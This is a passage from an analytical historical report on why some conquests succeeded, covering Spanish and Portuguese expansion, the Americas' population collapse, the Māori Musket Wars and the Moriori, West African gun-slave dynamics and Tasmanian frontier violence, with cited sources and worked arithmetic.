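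The Portuguese also relied heavily on other people. Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus find in *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* that non-Europeans seem to have made up the majority of soldiers in most Portuguese colonies, and that the government in Goa borrowed from Asian lenders to pay for war and trade. Because the invaders had local help in both Mexico and India, that help cannot by itself explain why only the invasion of Mexico produced an empire on land.

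### Four explanations

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond traces the Spanish victories to geography. Eurasia had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, and its long east–west axis let crops spread through similar climates. This led to dense farming populations, which developed states, metalworking, writing and cavalry, and caught diseases from their livestock. Diamond's account explains well why Spaniards had horses and steel and Incas did not. It also fits the contrast with India. People there had all these things too, and because they had lived with many of the same diseases, no epidemic emptied the coast for the Portuguese.

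The livestock argument is weak in places, since plague is a disease of rodents and the animal origin of smallpox is uncertain. Geography also affects societies too slowly to explain why Cortés lost in 1520 and won in 1521. Diamond's account explains what each side was likely to have when they met, but not what Tlaxcala would do.

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall denies that small bands of Spaniards brought down great empires with stunning speed. Oxford University Press (2021) sums up the objection by saying that the myth leaves out tens of thousands of Mesoamerican guides, warriors and translators. The siege of Tenochtitlan strongly supports Restall, as does the long resistance at Vilcabamba.

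Restall also ranks the steel sword above guns and horses. The reviewer in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education) replies that Restall underrates the mounted lancer, against whom people without horses had no effective defence. Cajamarca and Lima support the reviewer, but the gorges of Peru and the causeways of Tenochtitlan show how much horses depended on open ground. A more serious problem for Restall's account is that the allies did not end up in charge. Tlaxcala kept privileges under Spanish rule, but it presumably had not fought to become a subject of the king of Spain. Ships help explain this, because the Spaniards could replace their losses from overseas while epidemics kept reducing their allies' numbers.

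### Hoffman's contest

The economist Philip Hoffman asks why Europeans had become so good at using gunpowder weapons, which China had invented. In Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, he counts armed ships and artillery-proof forts as part of the same technology. In Hoffman (2012), *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, he attributes Europeans' skill to a contest that their rulers kept repeating.

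Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as a province or glory. They put in z₁ and z₂ units of military effort, at costs of c₁ and c₂ per unit. Ruler 1 wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂), so his expected gain is

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁

He adds effort until one more unit costs as much as it is expected to bring in. Ruler 2 does the same, which gives two conditions:

P × z₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

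Adding them gives P/(z₁ + z₂) = c₁ + c₂, and therefore

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Total military spending, measured in these units, rises with the value of the prize and falls with the cost of raising taxes and troops. A ruler must also pay a fixed cost for an army or navy before he can compete. Ruler 2's expected gain before subtracting this fixed cost is P × c₁²/(c₁ + c₂)², so a ruler with much higher costs than his rival does better to stay out.

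For example, suppose the prize P is 100 and the fixed cost of fighting is 20. If both rulers have unit costs of 0.5, they put in 100 units between them, and each expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. That is more than 20, so both fight. If ruler 2's unit cost is 2 instead, he can expect only 4 before the fixed cost, so he won't fight. Ruler 1 then gets the prize without a war and has little reason to improve his guns.

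Military spending improves weapons because armies learn by using them. Suppose each unit of effort has a 1% chance of producing a useful change, such as a lighter cannon. With 100 units, the chance of at least one useful change is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Without war, no effort is made and the chance is zero. Rivals copy the changes that work, so the next war starts with better guns. Hoffman adds that this happens only if rulers fight with gunpowder, whereas China spent much of its effort fighting nomads, against whom early guns were less useful than horsemen.

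Hoffman (2006), in *Prices, the Military Revolution, and Western Europe's Comparative Advantage in Violence*, provides evidence of this learning, using prices from England, France and Germany to show sustained technical change in weapons long before the Industrial Revolution. If guns become cheaper relative to the metal and labour that go into them, gunmakers must be producing more from the same inputs. European powers fought often enough to learn, as they were at war for an average of 71% of the years from 1550 to 1600.

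Portugal fits the contest poorly. It was mostly at peace in Europe, and Carvalhal and colleagues note that its army at home rarely exceeded 20,000 men, yet it had an exceptional ocean-going navy in the sixteenth century. Hoffman could answer that Portugal bought guns and hired gunners from neighbours who did fight. That seems fair, but then constant war better explains what Europe as a whole could supply than who conquered whom. The timing is also awkward, because Hoffman dates European dominance in gunpowder to the 1700s, nearly two centuries after Cortés, whose men mostly fought with swords.

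### Weakness and deference

Jason Sharman rejects the military explanation almost entirely. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), he argues that European expeditions overseas did not use the new tactics and large armies of European warfare. He thinks that before industrialisation Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his later book, *Empires of the Weak*, he credits allies and disease for their success in the Americas, where they did set out to conquer.

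The Portuguese record on land mostly supports him. They took ports from small states and avoided fighting the large ones for the interior. But "deference" is an odd word for what they did at sea. They bombarded Calicut in 1500, on their second expedition to India, and later made Asian merchants buy passes to sail in their own waters. Naval guns had an effect there, though Muslim merchants from Kerala kept trading in defiance of the Portuguese.

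Subrahmanyam and Parker offer a way to reconcile much of this. They argue that even a slight military advantage was decisive against societies that had been isolated from Eurasian technology, but that the same men could not have destroyed the Mughal empire. In this report's terms, the lead over the Incas was wide and lasted for decades, while the lead in India was narrow and nearly gone in ten years. This does not account for disease, which did more than any weapon to decide what happened after the victories.

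### How many people died, and of what

Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. The middle half of their combinations runs from 44.8 to 78.2 million. Using a median estimate of 6 million for 1600, they calculated that the population had fallen by 54.5 million, or 90%.

They included every estimate without judging its quality, so their result is a summary of published estimates, not a new measurement. Older estimates vary widely. Kroeber and Rosenblat relied on early colonial counts and got very low numbers. Clark's survey gave about 40 million, Denevan's 54 million, and Dobyns, who worked back from assumed death rates, reached 112 million. The table compares each estimate with the same 6 million survivors.

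| Estimate | People in 1492 | Net loss by 1600 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroeber | 8.4 million | 2.4 million | 29% |
| Rosenblat | 13.4 million | 7.4 million | 55% |
| Clark | 40 million | 34 million | 85% |
| Denevan | 54 million | 48 million | 89% |
| Koch and colleagues | 60.5 million | 54.5 million | 90% |
| Dobyns | 112 million | 106 million | 95% |

Between Clark's estimate and the highest, the share of the population lost hardly changes, but the number of people lost triples. These are net losses over a century in which several generations lived and died, so part of the decline comes from children who were never born.

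Koch and colleagues regard epidemics as the cause of most of the deaths but do not divide the total between disease, forced labour and war. They show how disease alone could have caused most of the deaths. If eight new diseases each kill 30% of those still alive, 0.7⁸, or about 6%, remain. This assumes no recovery between epidemics. If the population had also grown by 1% a year for a century, about 16% would have remained, nearly three times as many. The final population therefore depends a good deal on what stopped people from having and raising children.

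Conquest sent men to distant mines, away from their fields and families. When too many people fell ill at once, nobody brought in the harvest or nursed the sick. Some researchers have blamed low genetic diversity for the high death rates among Indigenous people, but Koch and colleagues report no evidence that it made the diseases more severe.

The causes also multiply each other's effects, so any division of the deaths among them is misleading. Suppose measles kills 20 out of 100 well-fed people but 40 out of 100 in a starving mining camp. All 40 would have lived without measles, and 20 of them would have lived with enough food. It is therefore correct to attribute 100% of the deaths to measles and 50% to hunger, even though the shares add up to 150%.

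The causes of population decline also differed by place, and forced labour probably had its largest role in the Caribbean islands. On Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first colony, a count of 1508 found 60,000 indigenous people. Most estimates for the whole Caribbean in 1492 lie between 300,000 and 500,000. Smallpox reached Hispaniola only in 1518, and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci has argued that gold mining, displacement and the break-up of families caused most of the decline there. Other infections may have arrived earlier, so the late arrival of smallpox does not rule out disease as a cause.

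The epidemics are much easier to see in central Mexico. Smallpox struck in 1520, and by one estimate another disease killed up to 80% of the population in 1545–48, long after the main fighting had ended. By 1568 only about 2.7 million people lived there. In the Inca heartland, about 670,000 people remained in 1620, down from perhaps 9 million. Battles killed many people in both regions, and the civil war in Peru killed many more, but war must have directly caused only a fairly small share of a 90% decline.

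### Why the survivors had to work

The newcomers now controlled far more farmland than anyone could use. Koch and colleagues estimate that farmers abandoned some 56 million hectares. The land in use in 1492 came to about one hectare per person, and would have come to about ten for each survivor in 1600. Removing more people from the land would have earned the Spaniards almost nothing, since there were few settlers to take it over and none of them had come to do farm work. In the earlier arithmetic, r was low and p was high, especially after Spaniards found silver at Potosí, in today's Bolivia, in 1545.

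Under the encomienda, the first main system, the crown assigned a community to a Spaniard, who could demand tribute and labour from its members and was supposed to protect and convert them. He did not legally own their land. This worked best where people already paid tribute to a state, because he could use the local lords to collect it. His grant was worthless without the community, so he had a reason to keep people in place, though this was often not enough to make him keep them alive.

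The crown worried about the deaths among Indians and the power of the grant holders. In 1542 it banned new enslavement of Indians and tried to stop encomiendas from passing to heirs. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy, and the crown gave way on inheritance. Officials later allocated more of the labour themselves.

The largest result was the mita, which adapted an Inca system of rotating labour service. Between 1573 and 1812 it required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. A man might expect to serve one year in seven, but his turn came sooner as the population fell. The viceroy Francisco de Toledo also moved more than a million Andeans into planned towns, where officials could count them. Many fled to places where they did not owe the service.

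This is close to what Domar's hypothesis about Russian serfdom predicts for a country with few workers and plenty of spare land. Economists often credit the idea to both Domar and Herman Nieboer, a Dutch ethnologist who had proposed a version of it in 1900.

Central Mexico is a problem for the hypothesis. Its population was still falling in the early seventeenth century, so coercion should have increased. Instead, the government ended most compulsory farm labour in 1632, and employers relied more on wages, though they often used debts to hold workers. Zacatecas, the main silver-mining town in the north, had few settled farmers nearby and depended largely on paid miners. Even Potosí hired many free workers alongside the men drafted under the mita. Scarce labour gave employers everywhere a motive to coerce workers, but they could do so only where officials could find workers who left and send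 them back.

Where the local population had nearly disappeared, as in the Caribbean, or could escape inland, as in much of Brazil, colonists imported enslaved Africans. Traders had carried several hundred thousand to the Americas by 1650. The captives had no home village within reach, and many had some resistance to both European diseases and malaria. The crown's limits on enslaving Indians did not protect Africans. Importing them fits Domar's reasoning, except that owners had to buy workers whom others had captured.

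The mita's effects outlasted it by two centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared households on either side of a stretch of its old boundary where altitude and other conditions were similar. Households just inside the boundary today consume about 25% less than those just outside, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher.

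Dell traces part of the gap to landowners. The colonial government discouraged large estates inside the mita area because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, estate owners had the influence to get roads built, and families there now sell more of what they grow. But many of those estates also used coerced labour. The 25% is therefore the difference between two kinds of colonial rule, and the loss compared with leaving the villages alone might be larger.

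## Who got guns and horses first, 1640 to 1870

Spaniards and Incas differed in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of the outcome depended on steel and horses. Wars between neighbours allow a better comparison. The Māori peoples who fought one another in New Zealand in the 1820s shared a language and crops and had similar customs, but some of them got muskets years before the rest. Several of them met again after the latecomers had caught up, so we can compare the same opponents during and after the lead.

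### What a musket cost

Ngāpuhi, a Māori people of New Zealand's far north, took muskets into one of the first battles in which Māori used them, and lost. At Moremonui, in 1807 or 1808, their neighbours Ngāti Whātua ambushed them with hand weapons and attacked while they were reloading. Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but two of his brothers and an uncle were killed. According to NZHistory's *Hongi Hika*, by 1815 he was the undisputed leader of Ngāpuhi and was convinced that muskets would work if he had enough of them.

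Traders charged a great deal for bad guns. In 1820, one musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Keane's *Musket wars*. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley 1997) collects other prices from visitors' and missionaries' reports.

| Year | Price of one musket |
|---|---|
| 1813 | 8 pigs and 120 baskets of potatoes |
| 1820 | 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs (Keane) |
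| 1820 | 10 large pigs |
| 1827 | 10 large pigs or 120 baskets of potatoes |
| 1829 | 8 to 10 pigs |
| Early 1830s | half a ton of cleaned flax, for a better gun |

At Keane's price of 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs per musket, 300 muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets or up to 4,500 pigs. Even at ten pigs each, they would have cost 3,000.

Hongi got about that many guns without trading potatoes or pigs for them. In 1820 he sailed to England with the missionary Thomas Kendall, helped with a Māori dictionary at Cambridge and met King George IV, who gave him presents. On the way home in 1821, he traded most of the presents for 300 muskets in Sydney. British visitors had estimated in 1820 that there were about 500 muskets around the Bay of Islands, the main northern harbour, so his voyage may have increased that number by more than half.

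Māori bought most of their other muskets with food and flax. Ngāpuhi raids in 1818 brought back some 2,000 captives, whom Hongi put to work growing potatoes and dressing flax for the ships. The gun trade raised the value of a captive's work (p in the earlier arithmetic), and the guns made it easier to take more captives. Some Māori starved while pork and potatoes went to the traders. Gun owners also kept needing powder and lead, so Māori had to stay on good terms with Europeans who could supply them, as Te Papa's *War, migration, and change* points out.

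### Hongi's campaigns and the end of the lead

At first, a few guns were enough to win battles. The Ngāpuhi leader Te Morenga took 800 men raiding in 1818 with only 35 muskets. A veteran of a raid to Cook Strait the following year remembered that his party had four. He said that when the defenders of a fort climbed their towers to throw stones, the marksmen shot them down, and the other defenders believed a god had killed them and hardly resisted. Bentley attributes these early victories to surprise and fear, since the muskets were inaccurate and often misfired.

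The fear soon wore off. In 1821 Hongi attacked Ngāti Pāoa at Mauinaina, in today's Auckland, with about 1,000 muskets against their 100. Ngāti Pāoa charged and drove his men back in close fighting. Hongi then counterattacked with a wedge of warriors. His gunmen could step out of the wedge to fire and retreat into it when the enemy charged. Two musket balls hit Hongi, but he was wearing a coat of mail, one of the few English presents he had kept.

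Hongi defeated Waikato, a powerful people to the south, at Mātakitaki in 1822 and Te Arawa on an island in Lake Rotorua in 1823. Te Arawa reputedly had one musket. In 1825 he beat Ngāti Whātua, and by 1826 Ngāpuhi had avenged Moremonui. A musket ball wounded Hongi in 1827, and he died of the wound in 1828.

Ngāpuhi mostly took captives home and did not settle on the land of the people they defeated. Other peoples fought for land. In 1821 Waikato expelled Ngāti Toa from Kāwhia, a rich harbour on the west coast. Ngāti Toa moved south to the Kāpiti coast, where their leader Te Rauparaha expected to find more traders. From there they conquered much of the South Island. Waikato recovered from their defeat at Mātakitaki, invaded Taranaki in 1826 and forced several peoples there to leave. A group that had lost to one neighbour with more guns could still be the early holder of guns when it fought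 another.

According to Bentley, Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa had a gun for every warrior by 1830, and Waikato did by 1832. In 1831 alone, Sydney merchants sent 5,888 muskets to New Zealand. Defenders redesigned the pā, the Māori fort. They put up a light outer fence to hold attackers at close range and fired at them from a trench behind a second, stronger fence. Later builders angled the walls so that defenders could shoot along them, and hung bundles of green flax to deaden incoming shot.

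The balance then changed quickly. Ngāpuhi invaded Waikato again in 1832, ten years after Mātakitaki, and this time Waikato drove them off. In the South Island, Ngāi Tahu got muskets too and became much harder to beat. In late 1836 or early 1837 they surprised the last northern war party to come that far, killed its leader and took the rest prisoner. The trader Joel Polack observed in the 1830s that people had less to fear from one another now that their strength was "on an equal level".

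Ngāpuhi's lead in muskets lasted about twelve years, counting from the raids of 1818 to about 1830. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* calls the result a stalemate and says that large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death. The spread of guns was probably the main reason, but people were also tired of war, European diseases were spreading, and missionaries were urging peace. Ngāpuhi could also no longer raise armies as large as Hongi's, so the contrast between 1822 and 1832 somewhat exaggerates the effect of the spread of guns alone.

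### How many people died

Nobody counted the dead, but Keane thinks about 20,000 people died from direct and indirect causes. NZHistory puts the population at perhaps 100,000, so roughly one person in five may have died over two decades. Some early writers blamed the wars for 60,000 to 80,000 deaths, which would be well over half the population.

The historian Angela Ballara has given good reasons to doubt the highest figures. According to a New Zealand Books review of her 2003 book *Taua*, she found that writers had inflated about 300 to 500 deaths at Kaiapoi to more than 1,400, and 60 at Te Tōtara to 1,000. Because the first count was inflated about three to five times and the second about seventeen times, dividing the national total by a single number would not correct it.

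Europeans also saw empty districts and assumed the inhabitants were dead, when many had taken refuge elsewhere and later came back. Missionaries had an interest in making the country sound desperate because they wanted more support from home. Even honest estimates differ depending on which indirect deaths they include. For example, a refugee who died of influenza in a crowded fort might be counted as a victim of the war or of the disease. Keane notes that disease later affected the Māori population much more than the wars had.

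### Muskets, potatoes or custom

Ballara rejects the name "Musket Wars". She argues that the wars came from tikanga, Māori custom, which required a group to answer offences against it, and that most of them would have happened without guns. Her argument is supported by a battle in 1819 in which Hongi's northern Ngāpuhi fought Te Morenga's southern Ngāpuhi with traditional weapons, although muskets were available, because the two sides were close kin and wanted to limit deaths. Long expeditions also predated muskets, and at least two peoples with few guns made them in these years.

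The reviewer, Rawiri Taonui, objects that she may underrate what happened when only one side had guns. The objection seems right to me about the victories, if not about the quarrels behind them. Ngāpuhi had wanted revenge for Moremonui since 1807 or 1808, but they got it only after Hongi had armed them. Custom supplied plenty of grievances, and muskets probably influenced which of them a group could act on and how many people died when it did.

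Ballara and another historian, James Belich, think the potato contributed more to the bloodshed than the musket. Ritual rules required men to grow the kūmara, or sweet potato, which kept them at home for much of the year. Women and captives could grow potatoes, which yielded more food per hectare, and war parties could carry them. But both sides could plant potatoes, so the crop explains the length of the expeditions better than it explains why Ngāpuhi kept winning. Potatoes also bought muskets, and men with muskets captured people to grow more potatoes, so there may be no sensible way to attribute the deaths to one or the other.

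### How twelve years became a legal title

The spread of muskets stopped most of the conquests but did not reverse them. In 1840 Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi, under which Britain went on to govern the country. From the 1860s the Native Land Court decided who owned Māori land. Its basic rule was to recognise whoever had held the land under Māori custom in 1840. By that year the big migrations had taken place, but most of the losers had not yet had a chance to go home. Keane describes how this rule turned the boundaries left by the musket wars into law.

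The choice of year greatly affected which land a tribe could claim. Ngāti Toa lived at Kāwhia harbour until they lost it in 1821, and they had taken the Kāpiti coast less than twenty years before the treaty was signed. If the court had chosen 1815, they would have had a claim to Kāwhia but not to the Kāpiti coast.

Boast (2010), in *Contextualising the Decisions of the Native Land Court*, finds that the court was sometimes quite independent of the government and less rigid than its critics claimed. Historians used to describe it as little more than a tool for moving land from Māori to settlers. Boast doubts that the court had much settled doctrine, but he counts the 1840 rule among its few basic principles. The rule rewarded the winners of a battle only if they also occupied the land.

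### The Chatham Islands

Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, from northern Taranaki, suffered from the rule at home before gaining the most from it elsewhere. In the 1820s Waikato Māori armed with muskets pushed them south to Cook Strait, where they quarrelled with their allies over the spoils of war. Some of their men had visited the Chatham Islands, about 900 km east of the South Island, on European ships. One reported that the islands were full of food and that the inhabitants "do not understand how to fight".

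The inhabitants were the Moriori, whose Polynesian ancestors had arrived by the 1400s. They had lived for centuries without outside contact. An early leader, Nunuku, had forbidden killing, and all the tribes on the islands kept his law. Sealers brought new diseases after 1800, and the population had fallen from about 2,000 to just under 1,700 by 1835, according to Te Ara's *From first settlement to 1860*.

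In November and December 1835 a British trading ship, the *Rodney*, carried about 900 Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama to the islands in two voyages. Te Ara says the two groups seized the ship, while Boast says they chartered it. Many arrived sick, and the Moriori nursed them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori held a council at Te Awapātiki. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. According to Te Ara, the elders answered that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the council decided not to kill.

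The invaders killed hundreds of people and enslaved the rest. In 1862 the surviving elders met at Te Awapātiki again and wrote down the names of those who had been alive in 1835, leaving out many children whose names nobody could remember. The table uses the totals in moriori.co.nz's *1862 Moriori Petition*.

| What had happened to them by 1862 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The invaders killed them | 226 | 14% |
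| They died in slavery | 1,336 | 80% |
| They were still alive | 101 | 6% |
| All names on the list | 1,663 | 100% |

Some accounts, including a Moriori witness's later testimony to the land court, put the number killed at about 300, and a letter of 1862 mentions 160 survivors instead of 101. These differences don't change the general picture, which is that far more people died in slavery than in the killings, nearly six times as many by the main figures. Causes of death in slavery included abuse, imported diseases and what Moriori called kongenge, or despair. Many of those alive in 1835 would have died within 27 years anyway, but in a free population births would have made up for most of those deaths.

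The Moriori grew potatoes and other vegetables, which their masters sold to whalers and later to the Australian goldfields. The masters needed this labour, but that did not protect the Moriori, just as the need for labour had not protected people under the encomienda in Spanish America.

The invaders' muskets can't have made much difference to the result, because the Moriori had decided not to kill anyone. Guns mattered earlier, in Taranaki, where attackers used them to drive the invaders from their homes. A European ship and the knowledge of where to sail it made the invasion possible.

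### The petitions and the judgment of 1870

Moriori elders wrote in 1859 to George Grey, a former governor of New Zealand who later returned to the post. In 1862 they sent him a 131-page petition in Moriori and Māori with thirty signatories. They set out their ancestry and asked Grey to end slavery, return their land and ship the invaders back to Taranaki. In 1863 the local magistrate announced that slavery was over, but he gave the Moriori no land.

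The Native Land Court came to the Chatham Islands in 1870. Wi Naera Pomare, who led the case for Ngāti Mutunga, told the court, "By the power of my arm we took possession." He had been a small child on the mainland during the conquest and was speaking for his people. The Moriori witnesses claimed the land through their ancestors and described the killings and their enslavement. The historian Michael King has argued that this testimony hurt their case, because under the court's rules it helped to prove that Ngāti Mutunga had conquered the islands and kept them.

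The court gave Ngāti Mutunga 97.3% of the land on the main island, according to Te Ara. The Moriori received a few reserves totalling about 4,100 acres, and nothing on Pitt Island, the second-largest island. In a table that Boast reproduces from the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates treaty breaches, the totals are 171,188 acres for Māori and 4,100 for Moriori, which would make the Moriori share 2.3% instead of 2.7%. Most of the Māori who were awarded land had already moved back to Taranaki.

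Ngāti Mutunga had gone back to Taranaki partly to recover their old land. But another court had already decided, in 1866, that people living on the Chathams had no claim in Taranaki, so the rule that gave Ngāti Mutunga the islands had also denied them their old home. Boast thinks this helps explain why they refused to give up more land to the Moriori. Ngāti Tama, who took no part in the 1870 hearing, did worse. In 1882 the land court gave much of their former territory to Ngāti Maniapoto, on the grounds that Ngāti Tama had been beaten and had left. Ngāti Tama then had no recognised land in either Taranaki or the Chathams.

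The Waitangi Tribunal concluded in 2001 that the Chatham awards were "patently wrong" and that the Moriori had been entitled to at least half the land, as the NZ Herald reported. The Tribunal also believed that a Māori panel would have decided differently in 1870, but Boast doubts this because such a panel might well have shared Ngāti Mutunga's view of conquest. About a thousand people identified as Moriori when Boast wrote. The dispute is still in the courts, where a Moriori trust wants judges to decide whether the government may lawfully make an agreement with Ngāti Mutunga over the islands (Mathieson 2026, *Tribe accuses New Zealand crown of bias over Indigenous land claims*).

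### Dutch guns and Spanish horses

Something similar had happened in North America two centuries earlier. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, were a league of five nations in what is now New York State. Around 1640 they began to get many guns from Dutch traders on the Hudson River, who wanted beaver furs. Their rivals the Wendat, or Huron, lived farther north and depended on the French, who were reluctant to sell guns to non-Christians. In 1648 and 1649 the Haudenosaunee destroyed several Wendat towns, and the survivors scattered. The Haudenosaunee broke up other neighbouring peoples over the next decade.

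Epidemics make this lead hard to measure. Smallpox and other diseases had killed perhaps half of the Wendat in the 1630s, and many Haudenosaunee too. The Haudenosaunee deaths were also a reason for war, because custom called for replacing dead relatives with captives. The Haudenosaunee tortured and killed some captives and adopted many others into their families. The Wendat confederacy ceased to exist, but many Wendat lived on as members of the nations that had destroyed it.

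The lead ended much as it did in New Zealand. The Susquehannock, who bought guns from other colonists, held off a large Haudenosaunee attack in 1663. By the 1690s the league was losing heavily to the French and their well-armed allies, and it made peace with them in 1701.

Getting horses first did not guarantee a lasting advantage. Apaches on the southern Plains had horses before the Comanche did, but by the second half of the eighteenth century the Comanche had driven most Apaches out of the region. The Comanche got horses around 1700, largely through their Ute allies, and reorganised their whole life around riding, herding and hunting bison. Many Apaches still spent part of the year growing crops along the rivers, where mounted raiders could easily find them. The Comanche also got French guns through other Native traders, while Spanish officials tried to keep guns from Native peoples.

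The Comanche did want the land, because bison and large horse herds needed grass and water. Everyone in the region already had some horses, so the spread of horses could not end the Comanche advantage as the spread of guns had ended Ngāpuhi's. Comanche power declined in the nineteenth century with epidemics, drought and the loss of the bison, and the United States Army defeated the last free bands in the 1870s.

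### Guns for captives in West Africa

West African states got muskets from European traders, and the export in greatest demand was slaves. A state that stayed out of the trade therefore risked facing its neighbours without guns. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described the result as an arms race in which a state had to raid or be raided.

To see why this is hard to escape, suppose two neighbouring states each decide whether to sell captives for guns. The numbers represent how well the first state does.

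| | Neighbour stays out | Neighbour buys guns |
|---|---|---|
| First state stays out | 10 | 2 |
| First state buys guns | 12 | 5 |

The first state does better by buying guns whether its neighbour buys them (5 instead of 2) or not (12 instead of 10). The neighbour faces the same choice, so both buy guns and get 5 each, although each would have got 10 if neither had bought them. These figures don't include the captives, who lose whenever either state buys guns.

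Many historians think this story is too simple. Some rulers said they fought for political reasons and sold prisoners only because they had them. Osei Bonsu, king of Asante in today's Ghana, said he could not make war "to catch slaves in the Bush, like a thief". On that view, the wars created the demand for guns.

Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tried to find out whether the guns or the captives came first. He compared how much gunpowder British ships carried to Africa each year from 1699 to 1807 with how many captives they took away. He used gunpowder because the customs records do not list guns separately. The two rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.80, but that could just mean that the whole trade was growing.

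So he looked at the timing. When powder shipments were higher than their long-run relation to the rest of the trade would predict, British ships took more captives the following year. If powder had only been a form of payment, the increase should have come in the same year. A delay would fit powder being used in raids, because capturing people and marching them to the coast takes time. The result held up in 17 tests in which he replaced powder with harmless goods. More captives also brought in more powder for two or three years, as one would expect if guns led to more raids and raids led to more guns.

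To test whether African demand explained the whole pattern, Whatley also used changes in the spare capacity of British powder mills, and got similar results. This check is useful but imperfect, because the mills were likely to have spare capacity when Britain was at peace, which was also when more slave ships could sail.

The direction of the effect seems more believable than its size. Whatley reports that a 1% increase in gunpowder raised slave exports by an average of 50% over a five-year cycle. Ten such increases in a row would multiply exports by about 58 (1.5¹⁰), and nothing like that happened when gunpowder shipments grew. His figures also cover the British trade as a whole, so we can't tell from them whether the states that got guns first did the raiding.

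The spread of guns calmed New Zealand but not West Africa, possibly because of what traders wanted in exchange for them. By the late eighteenth century European ships were bringing between 200,000 and 400,000 guns to Africa every year, so no coastal state could have kept a monopoly for long. Traders in New Zealand wanted pork, potatoes and flax, so once a Māori group had enough muskets, it could go back to ordinary farming and still pay for its powder. In West Africa traders wanted captives, so even a state with all the guns it needed could still have a reason to raid.

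## Settler frontiers, 1788 to 1910

Nineteenth-century buyers of Australian wool, Californian gold and Argentine beef wanted goods that settlers could produce with little or no help from the people already living there, whereas the traders who sold guns in West Africa wanted captives in return. Britain founded its first Australian colony in 1788. By 1910 settlers and their governments had taken most of the good farmland and pasture in North America, Australia and the far south of South America, and in several places they had destroyed the inhabitants as a group.

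### Cheaper conquest and dearer land

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), Daniel Headrick argues that historians had studied Europeans' motives for conquest and neglected their means. Malaria and the lack of transport kept Europeans out of most of tropical Africa until steamboats and quinine, a drug against malaria, let them in. Quick-firing rifles let them win battles cheaply, and railways, steamships and telegraph cables made the conquests worth keeping.

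Two voyages up the Niger show how much quinine helped Europeans survive there. On Macgregor Laird's expedition of 1832, only 9 of 48 Europeans survived. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went up the same river with 12 Europeans who took quinine daily, and all of them came back.

Guns improved just as quickly. Soldiers with muzzle-loading muskets fired two or three shots a minute and usually stood up to reload. From the 1860s, they could load rifles at the breech while lying down, and in 1884 Hiram Maxim built a machine gun that fired up to 600 rounds a minute. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed about 11,000 men and lost 48.

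These inventions lowered the cost of removing people (k in the earlier arithmetic) and of guarding them (g). Transport also raised r, the rent of emptied land. The economic historians Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson found that wheat cost about 58% more in Liverpool than in Chicago in 1870, but only 18% more in 1895. Suppose a load of wheat sold for 100 in Liverpool in both years. It would have sold for about 63 in Chicago in 1870 and 85 in 1895. If growing it and getting it to Chicago cost 55, the land's yearly surplus would have risen from 8 to 30. Real landowners gained less because the Liverpool price fell, but much remote land became worth farming for export.

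Refrigerated ships did the same for mutton and beef in the 1880s. In 1878 Argentina's congress voted to pay for an army campaign on the southern plains by selling bonds that buyers could exchange for the land the army was about to conquer.

Headrick's tools explain the conquest of tropical Africa better than they explain what happened in Australia or California. Settlers in Tasmania won their war by 1832 with slow-loading muskets, in a climate without malaria. Most of the killing in California took place before repeating rifles were common. Headrick stresses in a later book, *Power over Peoples* (2010), that the same weapons succeeded in some environments and failed in others. In Tasmania and California, the number of newcomers and the price of what they produced probably mattered more than the guns.

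### Sheep in Tasmania and Queensland

British soldiers, convicts and free settlers landed in Tasmania in 1803. Madley estimates in *Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910* (2004) that British policies destroyed between 4,000 and 7,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians, most of them by 1847. Grain and salted meat often arrived rotten, so the first settlers hunted kangaroo to survive. Game soon became scarce near the settlements, and hunters went farther inland, where they clashed with Aboriginal people who depended on the same animals.

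Sheep did much more damage. Their number rose from 54,600 in 1816 to 791,120 in 1828, or about 44 for every settler. By then nearly 30% of the island was pasture or cropland, including the best hunting grounds. The colony had six British men for every British woman, and sealers and stockmen abducted Aboriginal women, often after killing the men. Settlers also took children to work for them or to keep as pets.

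Aboriginal Tasmanians began a guerrilla war in 1826. They made more than a hundred attacks in two years, killed 42 Europeans, and doubled the number of attacks in 1828. About 450 soldiers were in the interior, but they had trained for European battles and could not catch people who knew the country. In November 1828 the lieutenant governor, George Arthur, declared martial law. He told settlers to shoot only after other ways of driving people off had failed, but the declaration made the killing legal. In 1830 he sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts in a long line, and they captured two people.

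Soldiers had failed to make the survivors surrender, but a builder named George Augustus Robinson talked most of them into it. The government moved about 200 people to Flinders Island, off the north coast, where most of them died of disease. In 1847 it brought the remaining 47 back. Families of Aboriginal women and sealers survived on the smaller islands, though the Tasmanians are commonly said to have died out. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal.

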